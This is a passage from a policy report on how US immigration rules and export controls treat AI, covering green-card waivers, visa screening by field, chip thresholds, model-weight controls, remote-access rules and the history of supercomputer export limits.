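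The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports more skilled immigration, stresses that the guidance only explained how the law applies to scientists and did not widen it. Applicants can also rely on evidence such as work in a research-intensive industry or a letter from an interested federal agency. The yearly White House research priorities count too, so the memo that Kratsios and Vought wrote for budget officials may also help a foreign scientist get a green card.

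The guidance survived into the second Trump administration, at least at first. Clark Hill's *USCIS Policy Manual Update and Recent Trends in EB-2 National Interest Waiver* (February 2025), a law firm's note, reports that USCIS still referred its officers to the White House list, but that a month earlier the agency had made the waiver harder to get. A shortage of workers in an occupation is no longer enough to show national importance, and an entrepreneur can't rely on broad claims about jobs and growth.

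### How an AI researcher might apply

Suppose a researcher from India has an American doctorate in machine learning and works on interpretability. She wants to develop a way to detect when a medical AI model bases its diagnosis on something irrelevant, such as a mark left by the scanner.

For the first part of the test, she could point to "Interpretability and control", which the White House added to its list in August 2026. That would help show that the field matters to the country, but she would still have to explain why her own project does. She might argue that hospitals everywhere could use the method, so its value would extend beyond one employer.

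For the second part, she would use her doctorate, her publications and letters from experts who know her work. IFP warns against filing for people with little on their record beyond the degree, even in a listed field. For the third, she could argue that a sponsored job would tie her to one company, while her research may need to move between a university, a hospital and a start-up.

She could file the petition herself and pay an extra fee for USCIS to decide within 45 business days. Approval would only let her apply for a green card when her turn came, which could take many years for somebody from India because of the present backlog.

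Two of the immigration lawyers behind the IFP article, Jonathan Grode and Joshua Rolf, tried something close to this. They filed a batch of petitions for people with doctorates in STEM fields, each with only a brief description of the person's research, contributions and job. USCIS approved all of them without asking for more evidence. This is encouraging and shows that a short petition could succeed at the time, but it is weak evidence of the average applicant's chances, because the lawyers chose the candidates and filed before the 2025 changes.

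The wording of the list may matter more for immigration than for budgets. Until August, a specialist in testing AI systems could cite the entry on AI assurance and assessment. Now she would have to argue that her work belongs under a neighbouring entry, or rely on the White House's caveat that the subfields are only illustrations. A solar power engineer has a bigger problem, because the White House has narrowed clean energy to nuclear energy. Both could still be eligible, since the list is only one kind of evidence, but they would have lost an easy argument.

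### What happened to the petitions

Official figures for STEM fields show a large shift towards the waiver after the guidance came out. The petitions below are all in the EB-2 green-card category, which covers advanced-degree professionals and people of exceptional ability.

| | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All STEM petitions in the category | 59,100 | 53,960 |
| Petitions for a national interest waiver | 9,260 | 20,950 |
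| Waiver petitions denied | 320 | 2,120 |

The waiver's share of petitions rose from about 16 per cent to 39 per cent. Clark Hill reports that waiver petitions across all fields had tripled by early 2025.

But the total fell, because ordinary sponsored petitions dropped by nearly 17,000 while waiver petitions rose by fewer than 12,000. The simplest reading is that many people who would once have needed an employer's sponsorship switched to the waiver. The switch helps them, because they can change jobs or start a company, but it is weak evidence that the list brought in scientists who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The pandemic and growing delays in the sponsored route could also explain part of the change, and the figures cover every STEM field, not only the listed ones.

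Denials grew faster than petitions. In 2019 there were between three and four denials for every hundred waiver petitions filed, and in 2023 there were about ten. The comparison is rough because USCIS may decide petitions after the year they were filed. IFP had expected something like this, since clearer guidance tends to attract weaker applications as well as strong ones.

### The "critical fields" that nobody defined

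Officials also use a person's field of study as a reason to deny them entry. Consular officers have long used the Technology Alert List, a guide to sensitive subjects, to help decide which visa applicants need a longer security check. In 2020 President Trump added a narrower restriction, Proclamation 10043, which barred visas for Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers with ties to certain institutions connected to the Chinese military.

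In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader policy, saying that the United States would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. He singled out people with links to the Communist Party and people "studying in critical fields". About 277,000 Chinese students were in the country at the time, according to *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025).

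The State Department's spokesperson, Tammy Bruce, declined the next day to give examples of critical fields. Boston University's *US DOS Announces Additional Vetting of Visas for Chinese Students* (2025) told students that the department had not explained how it would act, what a critical field was, or what criteria it would apply. It also pointed out that a visa is only an entry document. If the government revokes a student's visa, the student doesn't have to leave for that reason alone, but may be unable to return after a trip abroad.

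That August, President Trump said that the country would let in 600,000 Chinese students. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement, and a student choosing where to do a doctorate in AI could not have relied on either.

Supporters of screening by field argue that students can carry knowledge home. Bruce linked the policy to the theft of American research and its use by the Chinese military. Senator Jim Risch, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that Chinese students come to learn STEM subjects, that the Chinese government questions them when they return, and that it can threaten their families if they refuse to cooperate. He called all of these students agents of the Communist Party.

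Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who co-chaired a national roundtable on science and security, told Congress that the benefits of admitting Chinese students outweigh the risks. She cited NSF research showing that about 80 per cent of Chinese students who earned STEM doctorates in the United States were still there ten years later. She accepted that pressure on families was possible, but knew of no evidence that it had led to a significant loss of scientific information.

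Zuber's argument is stronger, although neither side has good data on what has leaked. Risch's claim about every student can't be right if most of those with doctorates stay to work in American universities and companies. But one in five of a large group is still a lot of people, and the absence of known cases is weaker evidence when the activity is secret. Universities also benefit from these students, which gives them a reason to play down the danger.

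MIT takes what seems a reasonable middle course by not accepting postdoctoral researchers from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the military. Proclamation 10043 similarly restricts people based on their institutions. A ban by field would exclude a student who studies AI for crop diseases and could miss a military officer enrolled in an unlisted subject.

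### One label, two decisions

No official has said that "critical fields" means the technologies on the White House list, but it is hard to imagine a definition that leaves out AI, given the stated worry about technology reaching the Chinese military. USCIS could therefore accept a Chinese graduate student's study of machine learning as a reason to let him stay permanently, while the State Department treated it as a reason to cancel his visa.

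The White House has not settled this tension. In its August strategy, it wants both to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in critical fields and to protect universities from recruitment and espionage by adversaries. A month earlier, Kratsios and Vought wanted science training programmes to select "the best and brightest Americans".

Congress may sharpen the conflict. It has already restricted Chinese citizens from working at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories without a waiver. In 2025 a group of senior Republican senators wanted to extend the restriction to all 17 Energy Department laboratories, including Argonne and Oak Ridge, where the new AI supercomputers would go. A Chinese AI researcher might then be approved for a green card partly because AI is nationally important, but be unable to work at the laboratories where the government does much of its own AI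 research.

These policies can be compatible, because a government can want most foreign AI researchers and fear a few. It can separate the two groups by looking at each person's history. Using their field as the test causes trouble because both groups share it.

Neither decision depends on whether the work is dangerous. A Canadian who builds AI agents that break into computer systems could cite the White House list's entry on "AI-enabled and autonomous cyber capabilities", and a Chinese citizen with no military ties who designs safeguards against those agents could cite "adversarial robustness and AI security". The list would therefore help both with the first part of the waiver test. Under Rubio's announcement, only the Chinese researcher would have reason to worry about a visa.

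An officer who noticed the difference could perhaps take it into account, since the third part of the test involves a general judgement about what benefits the country. But immigration officers are poorly placed to judge whether an AI project is safe. They see a petition once, usually before the work is finished, and its author has a strong incentive to emphasise the benefits. A duty on the laboratory to test what it builds would cover both researchers' projects, regardless of their nationality.

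## How do export control lists reach AI?

Export controls need more exact terms than immigration screening, where an officer can accept "artificial intelligence" to describe somebody's work. A company that ships the wrong item to the wrong country can face criminal penalties, so the Commerce Control List describes particular products. Officials have struggled to write an entry for AI and have mostly controlled the chips it runs on instead.

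### From item to licence

The list has ten categories, such as electronics, computers, and lasers and sensors. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020) explains that each category has the same five groups: equipment and components, testing and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Every listed item has a classification number built from its category and group. Three numbers matter for AI:

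| Number | Category | Group | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090 | Electronics | Equipment and components | Advanced AI chips |
| 0D521 | Nuclear and miscellaneous | Software | Since 2020, a type of software for analysing satellite images |
| 4E091 | Computers | Technology | The weights of some AI models, until November 2026 |

Suppose an American company wants to sell Nvidia H100 chips, a common type of AI chip, to a data centre in Brazil. It would go through roughly these steps:

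1. **Classify the item.** The H100 is fast enough to fall under 3A090.
2. **Find the reason for control.** Each entry gives at least one, such as national security, nuclear non-proliferation or antiterrorism. The main reason for 3A090 is regional stability, meaning the risk that exports will upset a military balance.
3. **Check the destination.** The reason and the country together usually decide whether the seller needs a licence. Brazil has needed one for these chips since November 2026, while Portugal does not.
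4. **Look for an exception.** If the data centre belongs to an American company, the seller can skip the licence and file reports instead.
5. **Check the customer and the purpose.** Even a sale to Portugal needs a licence if the seller knows that the chips will serve certain Chinese customers.
6. **Apply.** BIS has nine days to decide, ask for more information or refer the application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. The whole process, including disputes between departments, should take no more than 90 days.

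Nearly all American products come under the export regulations, so even if an item isn't on the list, BIS can still stop a sale because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do.

The penalties for violating export controls are much heavier than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A person who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. The civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal sale of $2 billion in chips could bring a fine of $4 billion.

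### How a listing affects foreign investment

A listing also affects who can invest in the company that makes the item. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, and the President can block them. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's powers to some minority stakes in businesses that work with "critical technologies". The committee can review these stakes only if they give the investor something beyond a financial return, such as a board seat or access to unpublished technical information.

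Congress defined critical technologies largely by pointing to existing control lists. Most items on the Commerce Control List qualify, but not those controlled only for antiterrorism or a few other reasons. If the company would need a licence to export its technology to the investor, the parties generally have to notify the committee at least 30 days before completing the deal. The fine for failing to notify can be as large as the investment.

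A Californian start-up that designs chips covered by 3A090 might want to sell 8 per cent of its shares, with a board seat, to a fund in Singapore. Until November 2026, it could in practice have sent its designs to Singapore without a licence, so notifying the committee of the deal would usually have been voluntary. BIS then added a licence requirement for Singapore that covers technology as well as chips, so the same deal would now probably require notification.

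AI's place on the White House's priority list has no such automatic effect. A company that only writes AI software may own nothing that counts as a critical technology. The committee can still review a foreign takeover of that company, or a smaller foreign investment if the company holds sensitive personal data.

### Trying to list AI itself

Congress wanted the control list to keep up with new technology. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it ordered a continuing search for "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and that existing controls did not cover. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments were to take part. For each technology they had to consider:

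- how far other countries had developed it
- what a control would do to its development in the United States
- whether a control would actually slow its spread

The public could then comment. If officials chose a technology, exporters would at least need a licence to send it to countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

In November 2018 BIS published a notice asking for help identifying emerging technologies. It listed 14 broad categories, including "artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning technology", with examples such as neural networks, computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing and AI chips. The notice itself imposed no controls, but many companies and universities feared that it would lead to controls on ordinary commercial software and on research with foreign colleagues. BIS received more than 200 comments.

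The AI control that followed, in January 2020, covered one kind of program. An analyst might use it to mark examples of a missile launcher in satellite photographs, train a neural network on them, and have the network find other launchers. An exporter needed a licence for every country except Canada, but only if the program did all four of these things:

- let the user pick out examples of an object through a graphical interface
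- standardised the examples' scale, colour and rotation
- trained a particular type of neural network to detect the object
- used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns

The entry did not cover programs that did the same job without a graphical interface. BIS used an older procedure for listing items temporarily while it sought agreement with other countries, so it is debatable whether this control strictly came from the 2018 Act's process. Even so, it was the only control on AI software issued soon after the notice.

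### Why the control was so small

A broad entry was hard to reconcile with the three considerations Congress had set. Other countries already had strong AI research, so an American licence requirement would not have kept neural networks from them. It would have burdened American companies and probably would not have slowed the technology's spread. Export rules also generally don't apply to published research, and much of the field shares its methods by publishing them.

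The term "artificial intelligence" was also too broad for a control list. The White House can use it on a priority list because misreading that list carries no criminal penalty. On a control list, it might cover a spam filter, a phone camera and a missile guidance system, and exporters would have had to apply for licences for all three or guess which one officials meant.

Image analysis was easier to describe, and its military use was obvious. The entry's precision made it workable, but also let a developer avoid it by leaving out one of the four features. Cremean (2026), in a law journal article on AI and the 2018 Act, describes the underlying conflict, which is that American AI can strengthen rivals' armed forces and economies, but excessive controls also do harm.

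### Why control moved to chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. BIS officials later said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy and manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

Chips suit a control list better than software does. Customs officers can count them, and engineers can measure their speed. Only a few companies can design or make the best ones, and training a leading AI model takes thousands of them. People can copy software across a border in seconds. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

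The disadvantage is that BIS can tell very little from a chip about what its owner will do with it. The same hardware can train a model to design medicines or to choose bombing targets. Chip controls will therefore restrict many harmless projects and won't affect a dangerous one that needs few chips.

### The formula and the thresholds

BIS needed a measure that would let it compare chips of different designs. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

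TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Most of the computation in AI models consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these steps the chip can do per second at its theoretical maximum. The 2 is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

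The H100 can do about 495 trillion of these steps per second with 16-bit numbers:

2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800

A chip can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so speed times bit length stays about the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a company from making a chip look faster or slower by quoting its speed at a different precision.

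The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a customer could combine several small, efficient chips that each fell below the TPP limit. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

These are the thresholds now in force for chips made for data centres:

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
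|---|---|---|
| a, the more powerful chips | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a, the more powerful chips | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b, the less powerful chips | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b, the less powerful chips | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the first row's threshold. The entry covers chips for other purposes, such as gaming, only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

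The 2022 BIS rule restricted chips based on both their processing speed and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS added performance density to the rule, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2023) described, and the rule then covered those chips too.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below the new limits. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence for the chip anyway. In earlier decades, American officials had struggled to keep speed limits for ordinary computers up to date, and they now had the same problem with AI chips.

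A chip over the threshold needs a licence, but the sale can still go ahead. Until January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) presumed that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the seller meets certain conditions, the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory is not too fast. The Nvidia H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, qualifies. BIS justified the change as a way to preserve American leadership in AI, which was also its reason for wanting strict controls. Its licensing decisions can therefore change with the administration's view of what leadership requires.

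### The rule that listed model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its most direct attempt to list AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, combined worldwide limits on chips with a new control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of some advanced models.

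The chip limits put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have had few restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes would have been almost entirely cut off. Most others would have had a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could get more.

The Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, which is essentially SB 53's threshold. SB 53 uses the threshold to decide who must report on risks, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send a covered model's weights to most countries, however safe the model was.

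There was good reason to worry about model weights, because an adversary who has them can run a model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor, as a Just Security essay on AI outputs explains. The essay also argues that focusing on weights leaves a gap, because an adversary may need only the model's answers.

BIS excluded open-weight models from the entry. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one, sensibly reasoning that there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is free to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source AI outside the controls. That is true, and it shows how little export controls can do about a product its maker gives away. The entry would also have covered less over time if open models had kept improving faster than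 closed ones.

The entry never had a practical effect. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule was still in the regulations, however, and for 18 months lawyers were unsure which parts applied. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026 and deleted 4E091.

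That leaves no entry specifically for the weights of advanced AI models. The government can still restrict particular models in other ways, as it did in June 2026, when it restricted two of Anthropic's models by sending the company a letter.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The same November 2026 rule tackled a weakness in the chip controls. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could often rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. This was usually legal. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

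BIS only partly reversed its earlier position. It attached the new requirement to the chips inside the data centre and left open whether using a hosted AI model counts as an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already serve them have 90 days from 19 November to get one.

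"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, which is a small number for a leading AI company. Even at their full theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS has therefore set the threshold far below what is needed to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The low threshold makes sense if BIS also wants to limit the computing power used to run existing models, which the rule mentions alongside training.

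Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count together if their operator has networked them to work as a unit. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected centres, though training one large model across them would be harder.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that they must file monthly reports in return. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this licence while a Malaysian competitor cannot, so the exemption helps American industry as well as security. The American company would still need a licence to rent a large number of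 the chips to a Chinese customer.

BIS also tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from having chips made abroad. Factories that make advanced chips already had to presume a chip was restricted unless they had good evidence otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is from one of the affected countries.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 Act to issue the rule without the usual notice and comment beforehand, so the public can comment only now that the rule is in force. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations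 who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. BIS staff answer exporters' technical questions, so they may now have to interpret wording they did not choose.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The remote-access requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or chooses posts on social media. BIS explains that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

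This distinction is based on use, although the system mostly classifies items by technical performance. Two Chinese companies could rent identical chips in the same building, and the data centre would need a licence to serve the one training a large language model but not the one recommending shoes to online shoppers. Wang and colleagues' case for regulating AI by its uses, discussed earlier, applies here too, because a limit on computing power alone would have disrupted online shopping to prevent a military danger that online shopping doesn't pose.

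However, it will be harder to enforce than a chip count. A customer can switch a rented chip to a different task within minutes, and the operator may not be able to see the work. BIS expects data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but a data centre can know who owns a retailer without knowing whether the retailer is also training a model.

BIS also considered only one kind of risk when it exempted recommender systems. The exemption doesn't mean that officials think other concerns, such as the systems' effects on children or on what people believe, are minor. The rule exempts these systems even though it lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats from advanced AI, and social media recommenders help determine how far false stories spread. A regulator responsible for those harms might have drawn the exemption differently.

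### What controls can do about open-weight models

The Diffusion Rule left out open-weight models, which Joe Khawam discusses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work "but only at the right chokepoints".

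The first half of that argument is hard to dispute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also notes that nobody can recall published weights. A licence requirement imposed the day after publication would do almost nothing.

How well export controls work depends partly on which chokepoints officials choose. Chips are the most obvious one, since a developer needs a great many to train a powerful model. Restricting them can slow a Chinese laboratory before it has anything to publish. Closed weights are another, because their owner still decides who gets them. Once weights are published, the options are much weaker. Running a model usually takes far less hardware than training it, so a small group could stay well below the 12 million TPP limit or use its own computers.

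Schiffer argues in an essay on technological power that export controls can't decide who leads in AI, but agrees that they impose real costs in chipmaking equipment. Khawam, writing in Just Security, accepts that controls may provide some time. Their views are probably closer than they sound, because Khawam is asking how to reduce a risk and Schiffer is asking how to win a competition. A delay might be useful for safety even if the United States loses its lead, as long as somebody uses the time to prepare.

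Other critics think that controls are the wrong tool for open models. An essay in Just Security argues against blanket bans on software exports, predicting that they would be porous and would reduce American influence. It recommends that officials judge the risks of each model and choose a suitable way to release it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published by the website Truth on the Market, recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and paying more attention to companies that provide access to models. That would help when people use an open model through a hosting company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts, but not when they download the model and run it themselves.

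Foreign supply is another difficulty. Lawfare reports that the day after the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two models in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers anywhere could use it. Z.ai must have trained the model long before the cutoff, but the cutoff gave foreign customers a reason to switch. American export law doesn't control whether a Chinese company publishes a model.

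China's government has the power to restrict its laboratories' open-weight releases, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that it has not settled how to balance openness with control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. If China restricted these releases, American controls on closed weights would become more useful, because there would be fewer free substitutes.

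Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that badly designed regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from those weapons.

Export controls have a more basic limitation against misuse because they depend on borders and nationality. Somebody in Ohio can download an open model and use it to plan an attack without exporting anything. Chip controls at least address the worry that the Chinese army will get a better model. But if the worry is that anyone might misuse a model, officials need to deal with that risk before the model is published, whoever developed it.

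Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but proposes requiring their developers to reduce significant and foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, as developers of closed models would have to. Such a requirement seems a better answer to misuse than an export licence, though an American law would still not bind a laboratory that publishes from China.

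A duty to test before publishing might also face a constitutional objection in the United States, because publishing weights may be a form of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks that the legal status of weights is unclear and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. A rule requiring only that developers test and report would probably be easier to defend than one that let an official forbid publication, but it would leave the decision to publish with the developer.

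## Did control lists keep up with computers and software?

American officials struggled to write lists for fast-moving technology long before they tried to list AI chips and model weights. From 1980, they kept a list of militarily critical technologies, limited the speed of computers that could be exported, restricted encryption and helped negotiate a control on hacking tools. Most of these controls went out of date, and some restricted people they weren't meant to affect. It is harder to tell whether they made anyone safer, because nobody can observe the weapons a foreign government would have built without the controls.

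### A list that export officials ignored

In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the Defense Department to identify technologies that, if exported, would significantly advance another country's military systems. The department published its first Militarily Critical Technologies List the following year. The list did not itself restrict exports. Defense experts would say which technologies mattered and at what level of performance, and the Commerce Department would incorporate their advice into the Commerce Control List. Congress wanted entries specific enough to guide decisions on individual licences.

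The list eventually had 20 sections and more than 500 data sheets, on subjects ranging from lasers to nuclear systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined it several times. In 1982, GAO reported that Commerce found the list too vague for licensing work. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that nine of the 20 sections had not changed since 1996, although the programme aimed to update each section every four years. The electronics section still described microprocessors as militarily critical at performance levels that Commerce had stopped controlling. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to use the list for export decisions, and that instruction was still in force in 2006.

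Poor checking was part of the problem. Volunteers from government, industry and universities drafted the sections, and their working groups had no shared definition of "militarily critical". Twenty Defense offices then had to validate each update. More than a third of the reviewers told GAO they lacked the technical knowledge to do so, and a quarter did not review the drafts at all. The programme's managers treated silence after 30 days as agreement, and told GAO the process was working well because reviewers seldom commented.

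The Defense Department tried to save the list. It doubled the programme's budget to $4 million in 2007, and in 2008 it set a two-year schedule for updates and told its own export control office to consult the list. It updated fifteen sections in 2009. Then, according to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), the department cut the budget to about $1.5 million, stopped updating the list in 2011, disbanded the expert groups and took the public version off the internet.

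Even while the list was funded, the export control office did not use it. The office relied on its 50 engineers and an informal network of experts who heard about new technology before any reference work could describe it. Commerce and State Department officials told GAO that the end of the updates had not hindered their licensing work, which suggests that the staff's expertise mattered more than the list. But an official from the list's programme pointed out that informal consultation leaves no record of why a technology counted as critical and does not ensure that similar cases get similar answers.

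Some officials used the list, though not the ones Congress had in mind. Those who protect weapons against tampering had built it into their software for identifying critical parts. The Defense Security Service, which tracks industrial espionage, used it to classify the technologies that foreign agents sought. Broad categories were good enough for that purpose, and when the updates stopped, the Service planned to write its own replacement. If the list kept any technology from an adversary, it was probably through uses like these.

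The Defense Department stopped updating the list in 2011 but was still legally required to keep it. In July 2015 the department asked to be released from this duty. The DoD Inspector General (2016) reported that Commerce opposed the request, partly because officials would have had to repeat the request every year. In August the President extended the 1979 Act's provisions, including the duty to keep the list. The Inspector General called the list "ineffective" and found that the department was instead using the State Department's list of weapons and the Commerce Control List, which the department's own experts were meant to advise on. Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act in 2018, when it passed the Export Control Reform Act.

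### Speed limits for computers

Supercomputers were easy to control at first because few existed and American companies made almost all of them. They were worth controlling because designers of nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines use them to replace some physical tests with calculations. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and required a licence above a set limit.

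The limits rose as follows. From 1996 they are the ones for a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
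| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a single ordinary chip was faster than the 1996 military limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts most new desktop computers of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. That is roughly 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer.

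Before setting the 1996 limits, the government commissioned a study that predicted that by 1997 machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available and impossible to control. As GAO later reported, the study also warned that trying to control slower machines would damage the credibility of export controls as a whole.

Chips were getting faster, and buyers could also link many cheap, unrestricted computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had already built clusters with about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. A research centre in India, a restricted country, had one. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine, because it depended heavily on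 the processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory.

Congress had tried to make sure that officials raised the limits for good reasons. From 1997 the President had to report on three things before each increase:

- whether other countries already sold computers of that speed
- all the military uses of such computers
- the effect of those uses on national security

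GAO found that the August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, though an earlier government study had identified 172 at or below the new limit. The President's report on the January 2002 increase predicted that ten companies would soon be selling machines of about 190,000 MTOPS, but according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one of the ten was making them. The increase began with a letter from an industry group. Defense officials told GAO that they based the level on the market and what they thought they could control, without regard to the military work such machines could do. Computers at or below the new limit could handle 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing.

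So the limits were sometimes too low and sometimes rose too soon. In 2001 exporters applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and Commerce approved 15, so the limit was hardly hurting American sales when the President more than doubled it. The United States also raised the limit without the agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries, then 33, that maintain common control lists and leave licensing to each member. The other members' limit was still 28,000 MTOPS.

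The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the measure with adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, the long numbers that scientific work needs. The formula multiplies a computer's speed by 0.9 for vector machines, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were especially useful for defence work, and by 0.3 for other computers. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

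If a vector machine and an ordinary cluster each perform one trillion 64-bit calculations per second, the vector machine scores 0.9 and needs a licence, while the cluster scores 0.3 and does not. Officials had accepted that they could not control clusters of ordinary machines and were concentrating on the specialised machines that few companies could build.

When BIS converted the old limits to the new unit, it found that some were badly out of date. One antiterrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 processor. BIS wrote that it had "repeatedly overlooked" another limit, in its rules on processing licences. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report on the new limit again fell short of what Congress required.

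Governments can amend a limit like this, however. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement raised it in December 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and again in 2015, according to the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

### Whether the computer limits bought time

The best evidence for the limits is that the restricted countries had trouble getting equivalent machines elsewhere. GAO's 1998 audit *Export Controls* found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to these countries from foreign sources without restrictions. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and the machines that Russia, China and India had built themselves were apparently limited.

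Clusters also weakened the controls less than the MTOPS figures suggest. Experts told GAO that a homemade cluster was harder to run than to build, because operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software does automatically. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. The limits could not keep China from getting a great deal of computing power, but they probably made that power slower and more laborious to use.

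Enforcement was weaker. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia got 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules. The United States wanted them back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial centre in the same town. American officials recovered a Sun Microsystems computer from a Chinese military institute in 1997, but by early 2002 they had about 700 inspections outstanding in China, whose government decided when inspectors could visit.

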